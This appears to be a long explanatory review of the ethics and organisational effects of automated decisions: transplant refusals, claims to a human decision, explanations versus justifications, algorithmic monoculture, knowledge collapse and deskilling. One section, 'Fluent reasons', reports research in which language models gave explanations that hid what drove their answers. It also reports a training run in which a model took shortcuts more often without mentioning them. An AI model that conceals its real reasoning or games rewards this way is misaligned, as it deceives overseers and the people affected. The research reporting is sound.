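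Grant and colleagues think such failures are a strong reason not to use opaque systems. Their argument does not obviously require a human being to make the whole decision. If the hospital used a short formula that its doctors understood, a doctor could see how much Bridget's kidneys had lowered her score and whether that made sense.

Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *What we informationally owe each other* (2021) that respecting people's autonomy includes giving them information about decisions that affect them. Bridget might want to know whether treating her kidneys first would change the decision. A machine could tell her that as well as a doctor could, provided the information was correct.

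### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made an argument about autonomous weapons that also fits Bridget's case. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but is unmoved by the moral reasons for sparing everyone else. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he never made a mistake. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon is like this soldier because it cannot act for moral reasons. They regard this as a serious objection, but one that large enough benefits, such as fewer civilian deaths, could outweigh.

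On this view, the model gave the right answer in Bridget's case, but it did not refuse her *because* the operation would probably kill her. Frank would have a complaint if Dr Haas had refused him out of dislike for smokers, even though the refusal was correct. But the model does not dislike Bridget, and refusing someone without a good motive is less clearly an insult than refusing them from a bad one.

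Purves and Jenkins, writing later with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a machine or a human soldier kills someone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for building military robots that can interpret blame and respond to it properly. A robot that changed its conduct when people blamed it would resemble the sociopath less, although the change might be only a trained response.

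### Changing places

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue from democratic equality that people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be a defendant. In their view, this makes jurors think "there but for the grace of God go I" and makes the verdict something citizens impose on themselves. Their argument implies that courts should not have robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

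They defend the idea mainly for criminal juries, but it applies quite naturally to Frank's case, because Dr Haas may also need new lungs one day. It applies less well where people's lives differ more. A wealthy judge is unlikely to claim a welfare payment like Owen's, so formal equality between judge and claimant may not produce much fellow feeling.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that changing places is valuable as a means to further ends, which a court with AI judges might achieve in other ways. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own decisions even if machines do not. For instance, if the point is to stop judges from treating others more harshly than they would want to be treated, a legislature could limit what a machine may impose.

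In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) think mercy is an end that a machine cannot serve even in principle. A judge who can imagine being the defendant may impose less than the law allows. This is a good reason to want human judges in criminal courts, but a weak reason to want a doctor to decide Bridget's case. If a doctor gave her the lungs out of mercy, another patient with a better chance would go without.

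We can compare the four answers by changing the case in two ways. In the first, the model's letter is as good as a letter can be. In the second, a doctor reads Bridget's file, agrees with the model and signs the refusal herself.

| | What Bridget lacks | Would a better letter from the model supply it? | Would a doctor who read the file and agreed supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susienka | Someone who bears the weight of refusing her | No | Yes, if the doctor makes the decision her own |
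| Grant and colleagues | Proper consideration of the facts about her | Only if it helps the staff understand what the result rests on | Yes, if the doctor can see what the result rests on |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | A decision made for the right reasons | No | Yes, if the danger of the operation is why she agrees |
| Brennan-Marquez and Henderson | A decision-maker who could be in her place | No | Yes |

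None of the four arguments rules out using the model for prediction at the hospital, but they do count against a doctor signing forty such letters in one morning.

### The claim to a human decision

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas objects to the view, common among computer scientists and economists, that ethics is just a matter of satisfying as many preferences as possible. People also care about the procedures that produce an outcome and about taking part in them. A defendant has an interest in a judge who can explain the sentence, take responsibility for it, and face the defendant as a fellow human being. Tasioulas thinks such interests could support a right to a human decision even if a machine's sentences were just as accurate.

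This is a moral claim, so it does not depend on whether any law recognises it. It is more persuasive for criminal sentences than for transplants. A criminal sentence expresses a community's condemnation, which may mean little unless a member of the community delivers it. Bridget's refusal is meant to send lungs to someone who will live, not to condemn anyone, so accuracy ought to count for more.

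Susienka supports such a right in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones. She would let people choose a machine instead if, for example, they belonged to a group that human judges had long treated unfairly. People could decline to use the right, just as defendants can decline a lawyer.

### The reply that people are owed better decisions

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its advocates. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, respect for the individual and the duty to give reasons. Huq concludes that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually address these concerns better. Such a decision comes from a system that officials test for accuracy and that protects due process, privacy and equality.

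On dignity, Huq points out that being judged by a person can be humiliating. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may discuss someone's failings in public, decide their case in minutes and dislike them too. A machine would at least be impersonal. He suspects that the wish for human contact may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation might not share.

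This is a fair warning against assuming that human decisions are dignified, but it concerns how people experience decisions, whereas Susienka claims that the hospital fails Bridget whether or not she minds. Huq recognises that legal examples cannot refute someone who simply holds that a legitimate state must involve people personally in decisions about them, but he does not find that view compelling.

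His reply about reasons is more damaging, because officials make many serious decisions without giving any. Police officers stop people in the street, the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, and legislatures change millions of lives with statutes that need not include a justification. A state that had to explain everything could not function. Huq adds that machine decisions also have reasons, because designers chose the goal, the data and the measure of success. Those reasons are set in advance and apply to everyone, which gives some protection against an official's whims. But they are reasons for using a certain kind of system, whereas someone like Owen wants to know why the office counted his mother's funeral money as savings.

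Huq also discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a chance of housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee looked into the result and found the error. Although her story seems to show why everyone should be able to reach a person, Huq replies that people whom the system had correctly refused would also appeal, and an official could not easily tell them from those wrongly refused. People with money and education would probably appeal more often. He would rather put the effort into fixing the database, which would also help those who never complain.

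The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, calls the resulting principle a right to a better decision, and thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision. He gives the example of eBay, where software settles disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But much less is at stake in a dispute over a purchase than in a lung transplant, and the customers may simply have been glad to get their money back.

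Huq and Coglianese both limit where they propose using machines. Huq confines the argument to large numbers of similar decisions with enough past data for good predictions, which leaves out many civil and criminal trials. Coglianese makes exceptions for unique circumstances and fundamental choices about values.

The argument for using a machine is strongest when it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose that, of every 100 patients who ought to receive a transplant, doctors would wrongly refuse six and the model three. If the hospital insisted on doctors, three more patients would be denied lungs, and it would be hard to justify this to them as respect for patients. Susienka allows that a society might reasonably choose the machine in such a case, so long as it recognises that something has been lost. In the case of Frank and Bridget, however, the model and Dr Haas both give the right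 answer, so accuracy cannot settle what the hospital owes Bridget.

### Statistics and the single patient

Susienka also objects to Bridget's refusal because the model drew on data about other people. She writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case", and that people deserve a judgement about their own case.

Taken literally, the claim about probability is false. If Bridget had to choose between an operation that kills one in ten patients like her and one that kills nine in ten, she would be foolish to ignore the figures. Dr Haas relied on other patients too, because earlier patients' outcomes are the only evidence doctors have that failing kidneys make a transplant dangerous. A figure of 15% does not show whether Bridget would have survived, but Dr Haas could not know whether Frank would survive either.

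A better argument starts from the fact that every patient belongs to many groups at once, with different survival rates. Suppose 15% of patients with failing kidneys survive the first year, but 25% of those who are also under 60 do. Nobody has a figure for those under 60 who climbed mountains until last summer, because there have been only three. Bridget can reasonably ask the hospital to consider every fact about her that bears on her chances, including facts that no designer expected. But as Huq notes, a machine can have detailed evidence about an individual, and a person can rely on crude generalisations. Bridget is asking for better information, which a human decision-maker does not guarantee.

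Statistics are more troubling when the question is what somebody did. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out and infers from the odds that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and it looks blue to her. If the screen turns out to have been red, the owner was unlucky, but the friend has reason to get her eyes checked, because her belief, unlike the owner's, was supposed to depend on the actual screen.

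If 90% of the people in a square rioted and a court convicted one of them on that figure alone, it would have convicted him whether he rioted or only watched. Huq accepts that such convictions would not deter people, since staying out of the riot would not keep them out of prison. But he treats deterrence as the state's interest, not the defendant's. He seems to dismiss the defendant's interest too quickly, because an innocent man surely has his own objection to a verdict that nothing he did could have changed. This objection does not help Bridget, whose hospital was predicting whether she would survive, not blaming her for anything.

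### Not knowing what one ought to do

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that both camps have overlooked normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains even when the facts are known. (Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge.)

Suppose Dr Haas has one pair of donor lungs and two suitable patients. The younger would gain slightly more years of life, and the older is much closer to death. Dr Haas is 60% confident that lungs should go to the patient who would gain the most years, and 40% confident that they should go to the patient in the most urgent danger. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each choice would be.

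| | If years matter most (60%) | If urgency matters most (40%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0 |
| Older patient | 9 | 10 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4 |

Dr Haas thinks urgency is probably the wrong principle for deciding who gets the lungs, but she still gives them to the older patient, whose case is more urgent. If the principle is wrong, little is lost by this choice, whereas giving the lungs to the younger patient might be a grave mistake. She could write to the younger patient that the other case was more urgent, but her actual reason was to avoid the worse moral error.

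Her letter would then lack what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the stated justification matches the considerations that produced the decision. Critics of machines often demand such explanations, especially from courts. Cox argues that human judges who respond rationally to normative uncertainty do not generally give them either, even if they are honest and unbiased. The demand for explanation is therefore no reason to prefer a human judge. However, Dr Haas could state her uncertainty in the letter, so the example shows only that people may not give aligned explanations in practice, not that they are unable to.

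Cox also criticises the right to a better decision, which assumes that somebody knows what "better" means. Designers usually fix a machine's objective in advance. If they build in only the view they find most likely, the system gives the lungs to the younger patient and ignores how much is at stake on the other view. It can also break dominance, a basic rule of rational choice that forbids choosing an option when another is at least as good on every view and better on one. If both patients would gain the same number of years, a system that counts only years might toss a coin. Dr Haas would choose the older patient, because he is the better choice on one of her views and an equally good choice on the other.

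Designers could reply by building in both views and the 60:40 weighting. They would then have to justify the weights and put years and urgency on a single scale. Philosophers disagree about whether moral views can be compared in this way. Dr Haas has the same problem, though she can change her mind when a new patient makes her doubt the weights. A language model is also less tied to values fixed in advance than the systems Cox mainly has in mind.

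The argument does expose a weakness in Huq's proposal. A well-calibrated model can accurately estimate that Bridget has a 15% chance of surviving the first year, but that estimate doesn't settle whether 15% is too low for the hospital to give her a transplant.

### How a result arose and what justifies it

Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want an explanation of how the decision came about or a justification of it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) connect explanation with motivating reasons, which are what moved someone to act, and justification with normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. If Dr Haas had refused Frank because he smoked and she disliked smokers, her dislike would explain the refusal, but the state of his kidneys would justify it.

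Babic and colleagues doubt that popular tools for explaining opaque models work as claimed. If a model refuses a loan to a man called Steve, for example, a tool called LIME builds a simple formula that gives the same result for him. LIME then uses the formula to identify what counted against him, such as his income or debts. But a formula this simple cannot match the model for every applicant, and the next applicant would get a different one. Babic and colleagues conclude that the tool produces a rationalisation after the event and does not reveal how the model works.

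Some people would judge a model by whether it is reliable and whether there is an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. On this view, people can trust a model that meets both conditions without understanding it. Patients take paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it. Appeal judges likewise check whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives.

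One of Babic and colleagues' own examples suggests that explanation still matters. They imagine a simple formula for allocating organs that uses accepted medical factors but also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that transparency is not enough, because understanding a system can destroy trust in it. But if the car decided a close case, the hospital could send the driver a plausible letter about age and kidneys, and the driver would suspect nothing. Only somebody who knew how the formula worked could discover the real cause. Bridget herself may not need to know how the model works, but somebody outside the hospital should be able to find out.

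Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, warns that the explanations people have moral reasons to want may be difficult or impossible to get from automated systems. *A Right to a Human Decision* raises the same problem with people, since judges and doctors are opaque too. However, *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) argues that algorithms should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations. Scale is one plausible reason for the higher standard. Dr Haas's dislike of smokers affects only her own patients, whereas a red-sports-car rule would affect patients in every hospital that bought the software.

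### Fluent reasons

Bridget's statistical model produced only a score. If the hospital replaced it with a language model, Bridget could receive a thoughtful letter about her kidneys and answers to any questions she had. The letter might give a good justification for the refusal, but her kidneys might not be the actual reason for it.

Graff argues in *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026) that the main philosophical accounts of motivating reasons all rule out attributing such reasons to AI systems, so explaining their outputs by citing such reasons is misleading. If this is right, no letter from a model states the model's reasons, however closely it matches the computation. But Bridget may be content to know whether her kidneys made the difference. The hospital can test this by rerunning her file with healthy kidneys, without deciding whether the model has motives. The lift company could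 run the same kind of test by changing Ines's training hours.

Tests of this kind have found that models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written explanations rarely mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer.

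Those models are old, but a newer case shows how training can make the problem worse. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that one training run had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The report concerns a model's working notes, not letters to patients, but a hospital could cause something similar by rewarding a model for producing acceptable reasons. Unacceptable reasons might then disappear from the letters but still affect the decisions.

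People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap, and many explained a choice they had not made.

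Position influenced the choices of both the shoppers and the early language models, but their explanations cited the merits of the chosen option. This makes it hard to argue that Frank is better off with a human decision-maker because a person's stated reasons actually produce the decision and a machine's do not. But the psychological experiments concerned trivial choices that took seconds, whereas Dr Haas spent an evening on Frank's file. If she made notes, they would show what she was considering before she decided. Her account could still be wrong, but the experiments with stockings and photographs are weak evidence that it is.

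Giving a reason also creates a commitment. If Dr Haas tells Frank that his kidneys ruled out a transplant and accepts a similar patient next month, Frank can ask her what the difference was. She then has to identify a difference or admit a mistake. A language model can write the same sentence in a letter to Bridget, but the letter commits nobody unless the hospital adopts it. A doctor who has read Bridget's file and agrees with the letter could sign it, and would then owe her an answer if the next patient with failing kidneys got a transplant.

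## Models of what an organisation stops learning

Ines lost her job, and Bridget did not get her transplant. An organisation can also miss out on knowledge it would have gained later, without anyone having a complaint. Because this loss is hard to observe, most work on it uses theory and mathematical models to show what would follow if certain assumptions held.

### Exploring and exploiting

Much of this work starts from a 1991 paper by James March. He distinguished exploitation, using and refining methods an organisation already knows, from exploration, trying methods that may not work. A restaurant that serves the same best-selling dishes every night makes money but never discovers better ones. If it changes the whole menu daily, the cooks never learn to make anything well. March thought organisations tend to drift towards exploitation because its rewards come sooner and are more certain.

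James March's "Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning" (1991) simulates an organisation whose members hold beliefs about the world, some of them wrong. The organisation also has a "code", its official view. Members gradually adopt the code, and the code takes in the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members learned the code slowly, because fast learners gave up correct beliefs before the code could absorb them. Some staff turnover also helped, because newcomers knew less than the people they replaced but had different beliefs.

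Software that every employee follows from the first day is rather like a code that everyone adopts at once. But March's result depends on the code having no source of knowledge except the members. The result would be weaker if the software could run experiments, or if employees kept forming their own views while using it.

### Fewer routines and less idea why they work

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, apply similar reasoning to trained statistical models. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, had described organisations as learning by turning lessons from their history into routines. Suppose Ines's old company has four depots, and each has its own routine for replacing the motors that open lift doors. One goes by age, another by noise and a third by the number of trips, while the fourth replaces motors early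 in buildings near the sea. The company then trains a model on all the repair records and tells every depot to follow it. The argument runs as follows:

1. People develop varied ways of acting from their own experience and values, whereas the model gives the answer that best fits past data.
2. Four routines therefore become one, and the company has fewer to compare.
3. Staff also know less about why a routine works (salt corrodes the contacts), where it applies (near the sea) and what carries over to other equipment.
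4. With fewer alternatives and less understanding, the company concentrates on what has worked recently and overlooks what might work later. Management scholars call this the myopia of learning.

The model may predict motor failures better than any of the depots did. Problems arise when the manufacturer introduces a new motor, for which there are no records, and nobody remembers about the salt.

This is a theory, and Balasubramanian and colleagues say some conditions would reduce the risk and others would increase it. Much depends on the second step, which a company can prevent by using different models in different depots, or by having one depot depart from the model's advice for a year and comparing the results. Such experiments might produce more variety than the depots ever had under human managers, who also copy each other. The third step is less certain now than it was in 2022, because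 a language model can suggest that salt might be the cause. Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, acknowledges that the research did not consider generative AI, but maintains that in many contexts people are still better at recognising and correcting mistakes.

Organisations also forget without AI. Gerlach and Lange (2026) point out in *Fading Memories* that older, rule-based software slows this forgetting by storing knowledge in a stable form. A written rule about motors near the sea, for example, stays in the program until somebody changes it. Machine-learning systems bring new risks because their predictions depend on historical data.

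### From helping people to replacing them

Raisch and Krakowski argue that managers cannot for long keep automation, in which machines take over a task, separate from augmentation, in which people and machines work closely together on it. They call this the automation-augmentation paradox. If they are right, the obvious remedy of letting software advise while people decide may not last.

Besides the hiring system at JP Morgan Chase, they describe Symrise, a fragrance company. Its master perfumers spent two years working with a system that looked for links between groups of customers and combinations of ingredients in a database of 1.7 million fragrances. The perfumers confirmed some links, rejected others and added their own. By then the model was reliable enough to propose new formulas without them. This created new joint work before and after the automated step. Perfumers now enter a customer's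 wishes and adjust them after seeing the results. They also choose a formula by smell and refine it with the machine, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

Automated tasks may need people again when conditions change. JP Morgan Chase's hiring criteria came from data on existing employees. If bankers come to need advanced data science, those criteria will not select for it, and experienced managers will have to work with the system again. A bank that has dismissed those managers, or let their skills lapse, will struggle to make that change. Raisch and Krakowski also warn against relying only on augmentation. Augmentation projects are expensive and often fail, and managers may keep spending to justify what they have already spent. They recommend moving deliberately between automation and augmentation, with people responsible for the process as a whole.

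Two companies are too few to show how often machines go from helping people to replacing them. The argument also assumes that only people can adapt a system to new conditions. Raisch and Krakowski wrote that a machine trained for one task cannot take on another, but language models now can. If software could revise its own hiring criteria, the bank would need its experts less, though someone would still have to judge whether the new criteria were sensible.

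### Many firms with one algorithm

Variety between organisations can also disappear. Suppose managers at ten firms each wrongly reject a good applicant one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If the firms all buy the same algorithm, which makes this mistake one time in ten, each firm makes half as many mistakes, but the chance that all ten reject her rises to one in ten.

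This is bad for her, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that the firms can lose too. In their model, two firms rank the same applicants, and each has one vacancy. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available. A firm can use its own manager's ranking, which is independent of the other manager's, or buy a more accurate algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking.

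In an invented example, Greta, Yusuf and Colin apply to two lift companies. Only Greta and Yusuf would be good technicians. A manager ranks Colin first 30% of the time, second 40% and last 30%. The algorithm ranks him first 10% of the time, second 60% and last 30%. Each ranks Greta above Yusuf half the time. If only one company were hiring, it would therefore get a good technician 90% of the time with the algorithm and 70% with a manager.

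If both companies use the algorithm, the one that hires first still succeeds 90% of the time. The other has to take the second name on the same list, who is good only when Colin is first or last. That happens 40% of the time, so the two companies average 65%.

With two managers, the company that hires first succeeds 70% of the time. In the other 30% it has taken Colin, so the second company is bound to get someone good. Otherwise the second company's manager has an even chance of preferring the remaining good applicant to Colin. The second company's success rate is therefore 30% plus half of 70%, or 65%, and the average is 67.5%. The same method gives a company's chances when the two choose differently:

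| Chance of hiring a good technician | Other company uses its manager | Other company uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own manager | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Company uses the algorithm | 81% | 65% |

Each company does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. They are harmed when the shared list ranks the candidates Yusuf, Colin, Greta, because both companies then pass over Greta, whereas a second manager might well have put her above Colin. Since neither company hires her, neither finds out about the mistake.

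Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly general conditions, however good the managers are, some algorithm more accurate than them will have this effect. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the company hiring second does better when its rival ranks people less accurately. The result depends on the algorithm making the same errors for all its customers, and on it being only moderately better than the managers, because a perfect algorithm would always put Colin last.

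Later work suggests that the losses are usually small, as they are in this example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk there. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the harm is at most modest when firms choose rationally whether to adopt the shared technology. It also reports simulations in which all firms share one score for each applicant, calculated as the average of many independent estimates. Averaging keeps information that is lost when every firm relies on the same single estimate. The danger therefore comes from having too few independent estimates of Greta, and companies that buy from different vendors may still face it if those vendors all built their products on the same language model.

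In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that pool what people know. They find that systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, but that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

### Where senior staff come from

Firms have little reason to pay for skills that an employee can take to a rival, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. But they can afford to train someone whose routine work covers the cost. A law firm, for example, can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. If software reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

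Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. They assume that apprentices cannot afford to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so the master prolongs the training to get more work from them (Kellogg Insight, 2026). AI makes an apprentice's routine work less valuable but may make a trained expert more productive. In a newer version of the paper, the outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could end such careers.

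Suppose a trained lawyer produces £120,000 of work a year and a novice who barely outperforms AI produces £40,000. The ratio is 3, so the career is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce £60,000 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2. AI would then have to raise the trained lawyer's output above about £163,000 to make the career safe again. The problem would also ease if trainees could borrow against their future earnings or sign an enforceable promise to repay the firm.

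Training can get worse even if every novice still has a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, assumes that novices learn tacit skills by working beside an expert and eventually become exactly as good as that expert. The best experts each train several novices, which spreads their methods. When machines take over more of the routine work, these experts hire fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire work for weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker teachers.

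In the long run, output in this model grows each generation by a factor of (N − I)^θ, where N is the amount of routine work in a project, I is the amount that machines do, and θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's numerical example, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5, so the factor is √1.7, or about 1.30. Then machines that are twice as productive as novices take over more of the work, raising I to 1.5, and the factor falls to √1.2, or about 1.10. Output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without the change. The lead shrinks to 41% after one generation and 19% after two, and by the third, output is slightly lower than it would have been.

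The best experts have no reason to prevent this, because novices without savings can offer them only free labour. The result depends on each expert running only one project. If automation saves the best experts so much time that they take on many more projects, they may train more novices than before, and growth then speeds up. New kinds of work for novices have the same effect. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm.

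The evidence so far is indirect. Ide cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. A Danish study found little effect on earnings. The model depends on which experts the displaced juniors went on to work for, and neither result shows this.

### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the worry to whole communities. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who puts effort into a puzzling case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. But she ignores the benefit to other doctors when she decides how much effort to make. If AI gives her good advice about the patient,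 she makes less effort, and the general knowledge that doctors share grows more slowly.

Because the world changes, old knowledge also goes out of date. If K is the stock of general knowledge, E is what people's efforts add to it and D is how much the world changes, then:

K next period = 1 / (1/(K + E) + D)

With invented values of K = 4, E = 1 and D = 0.05, the stock of general knowledge, K, stays at 4. If AI halves E to 0.5, K falls to about 3.67. Effort then pays off less because there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so E falls again.

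Whether knowledge stops declining depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4%, knowledge settles at a lower level. If the response is stronger, knowledge can fall to zero, and always does once AI's advice is accurate enough. People's welfare rises with the accuracy of the advice up to a point, then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could therefore raise welfare by making the advice less accurate. This would be hard to defend to a patient who needs good advice today.

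General knowledge collapses completely only if AI gives advice about particular cases without adding to that knowledge, and if the advice is useless without it. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can produce new general knowledge where a computer can check the results, as with mathematical proofs. When they include this in the model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, although more accurate advice about cases still reduces it. Better sharing of what people discover always helps. Professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make collapse less likely because they stop effort from falling too far.

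*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, although the prediction of collapse depends on it. As partial evidence, it cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. But fewer posts do not necessarily mean less new knowledge, since many questions on such a site repeat old ones.

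In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for assuming that everyone in a generation is identical and that generations do not overlap. Real organisations have experienced people who may care about teaching and have time for it. A hospital that paid its senior doctors to write up puzzling cases would keep adding to general knowledge even if AI advised on every patient.

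## Skill loss observed among working professionals

These mathematical models describe hypothetical doctors and novices who stop learning. Researchers have also looked for skill loss among real pilots, accountants and doctors, mostly in small studies. They are testing an idea from a paper about industrial control rooms.

### The hard cases that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a person watches it. Designers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator is left mostly with noticing when the system goes wrong and then taking over. Someone who once adjusted the plant by hand all day may now do so a few times a year, usually after something has gone wrong. The job then takes more skill than usual, but the operator has had less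 practice.

An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. Experts who are out of practice may overshoot too, and then cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or they are handling it badly. They also know less about what the plant is doing. Before automation, some operators came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm has no time for that.

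Skills fade partly from disuse, because people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. Practice can restore a skill lost this way, so Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator.

Reduced attention is a different problem from skill loss, because it can occur while the skill is intact. According to research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. More practice at running the plant would not help either, but an alarm might.

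The term "deskilling" is usually applied to two problems. One is the loss of a skill that someone already had. The other, never-skilling, affects people who join later and never acquire the skill, because a machine does the work that would have taught it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Lessons alone would not teach those skills, because they develop only through use and feedback.

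### Pilots without the computer

Airline pilots now spend much of a flight supervising automatic systems. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with some of these systems switched off. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer, which works out the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

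The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, though only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls. When the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course on one of 48 occasions and the assigned altitude on five. This was statistically no worse than when they used the autopilot.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none practised. Nearly all could still work the equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing. Three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

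The experimenters also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. Twelve followed the faulty one until an altitude alarm sounded. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to trigger the warning, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

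Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found a similar pattern in a 1971 experiment. After four months without flying, pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but remembered procedures significantly less well. Casner and colleagues suspect that attention also matters, because pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). They suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer is doing lose the ability to do it themselves.

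The study cannot confirm this. It measured mind-wandering in the same session as the errors, so some pilots may simply be less attentive people. It did not test the pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. Practice is not a sure remedy either. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

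### Accountants after the software had gone

Skill loss is hard to observe while a system works, and companies rarely switch a useful system off. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish firm that did. For at least seven years, its accountants had used a program for fixed assets, such as machinery, whose cost a company writes off over several years. In Finland, the amounts written off in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return, and the company has to track the difference. The program did this and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm decided to replace it with a general accounting system that did neither.

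The accountants could not specify everything they needed from the new system because they did not know everything the old one had done. The firm left out the function that allocated these differences, having mistaken it for a luxury feature. For two years nobody allocated them, and the accountants found out only when the balance sheet did not add up. The old program had included explanations of its logic, but the accountants had rarely opened them. One said, "I did not really need to think about such things."

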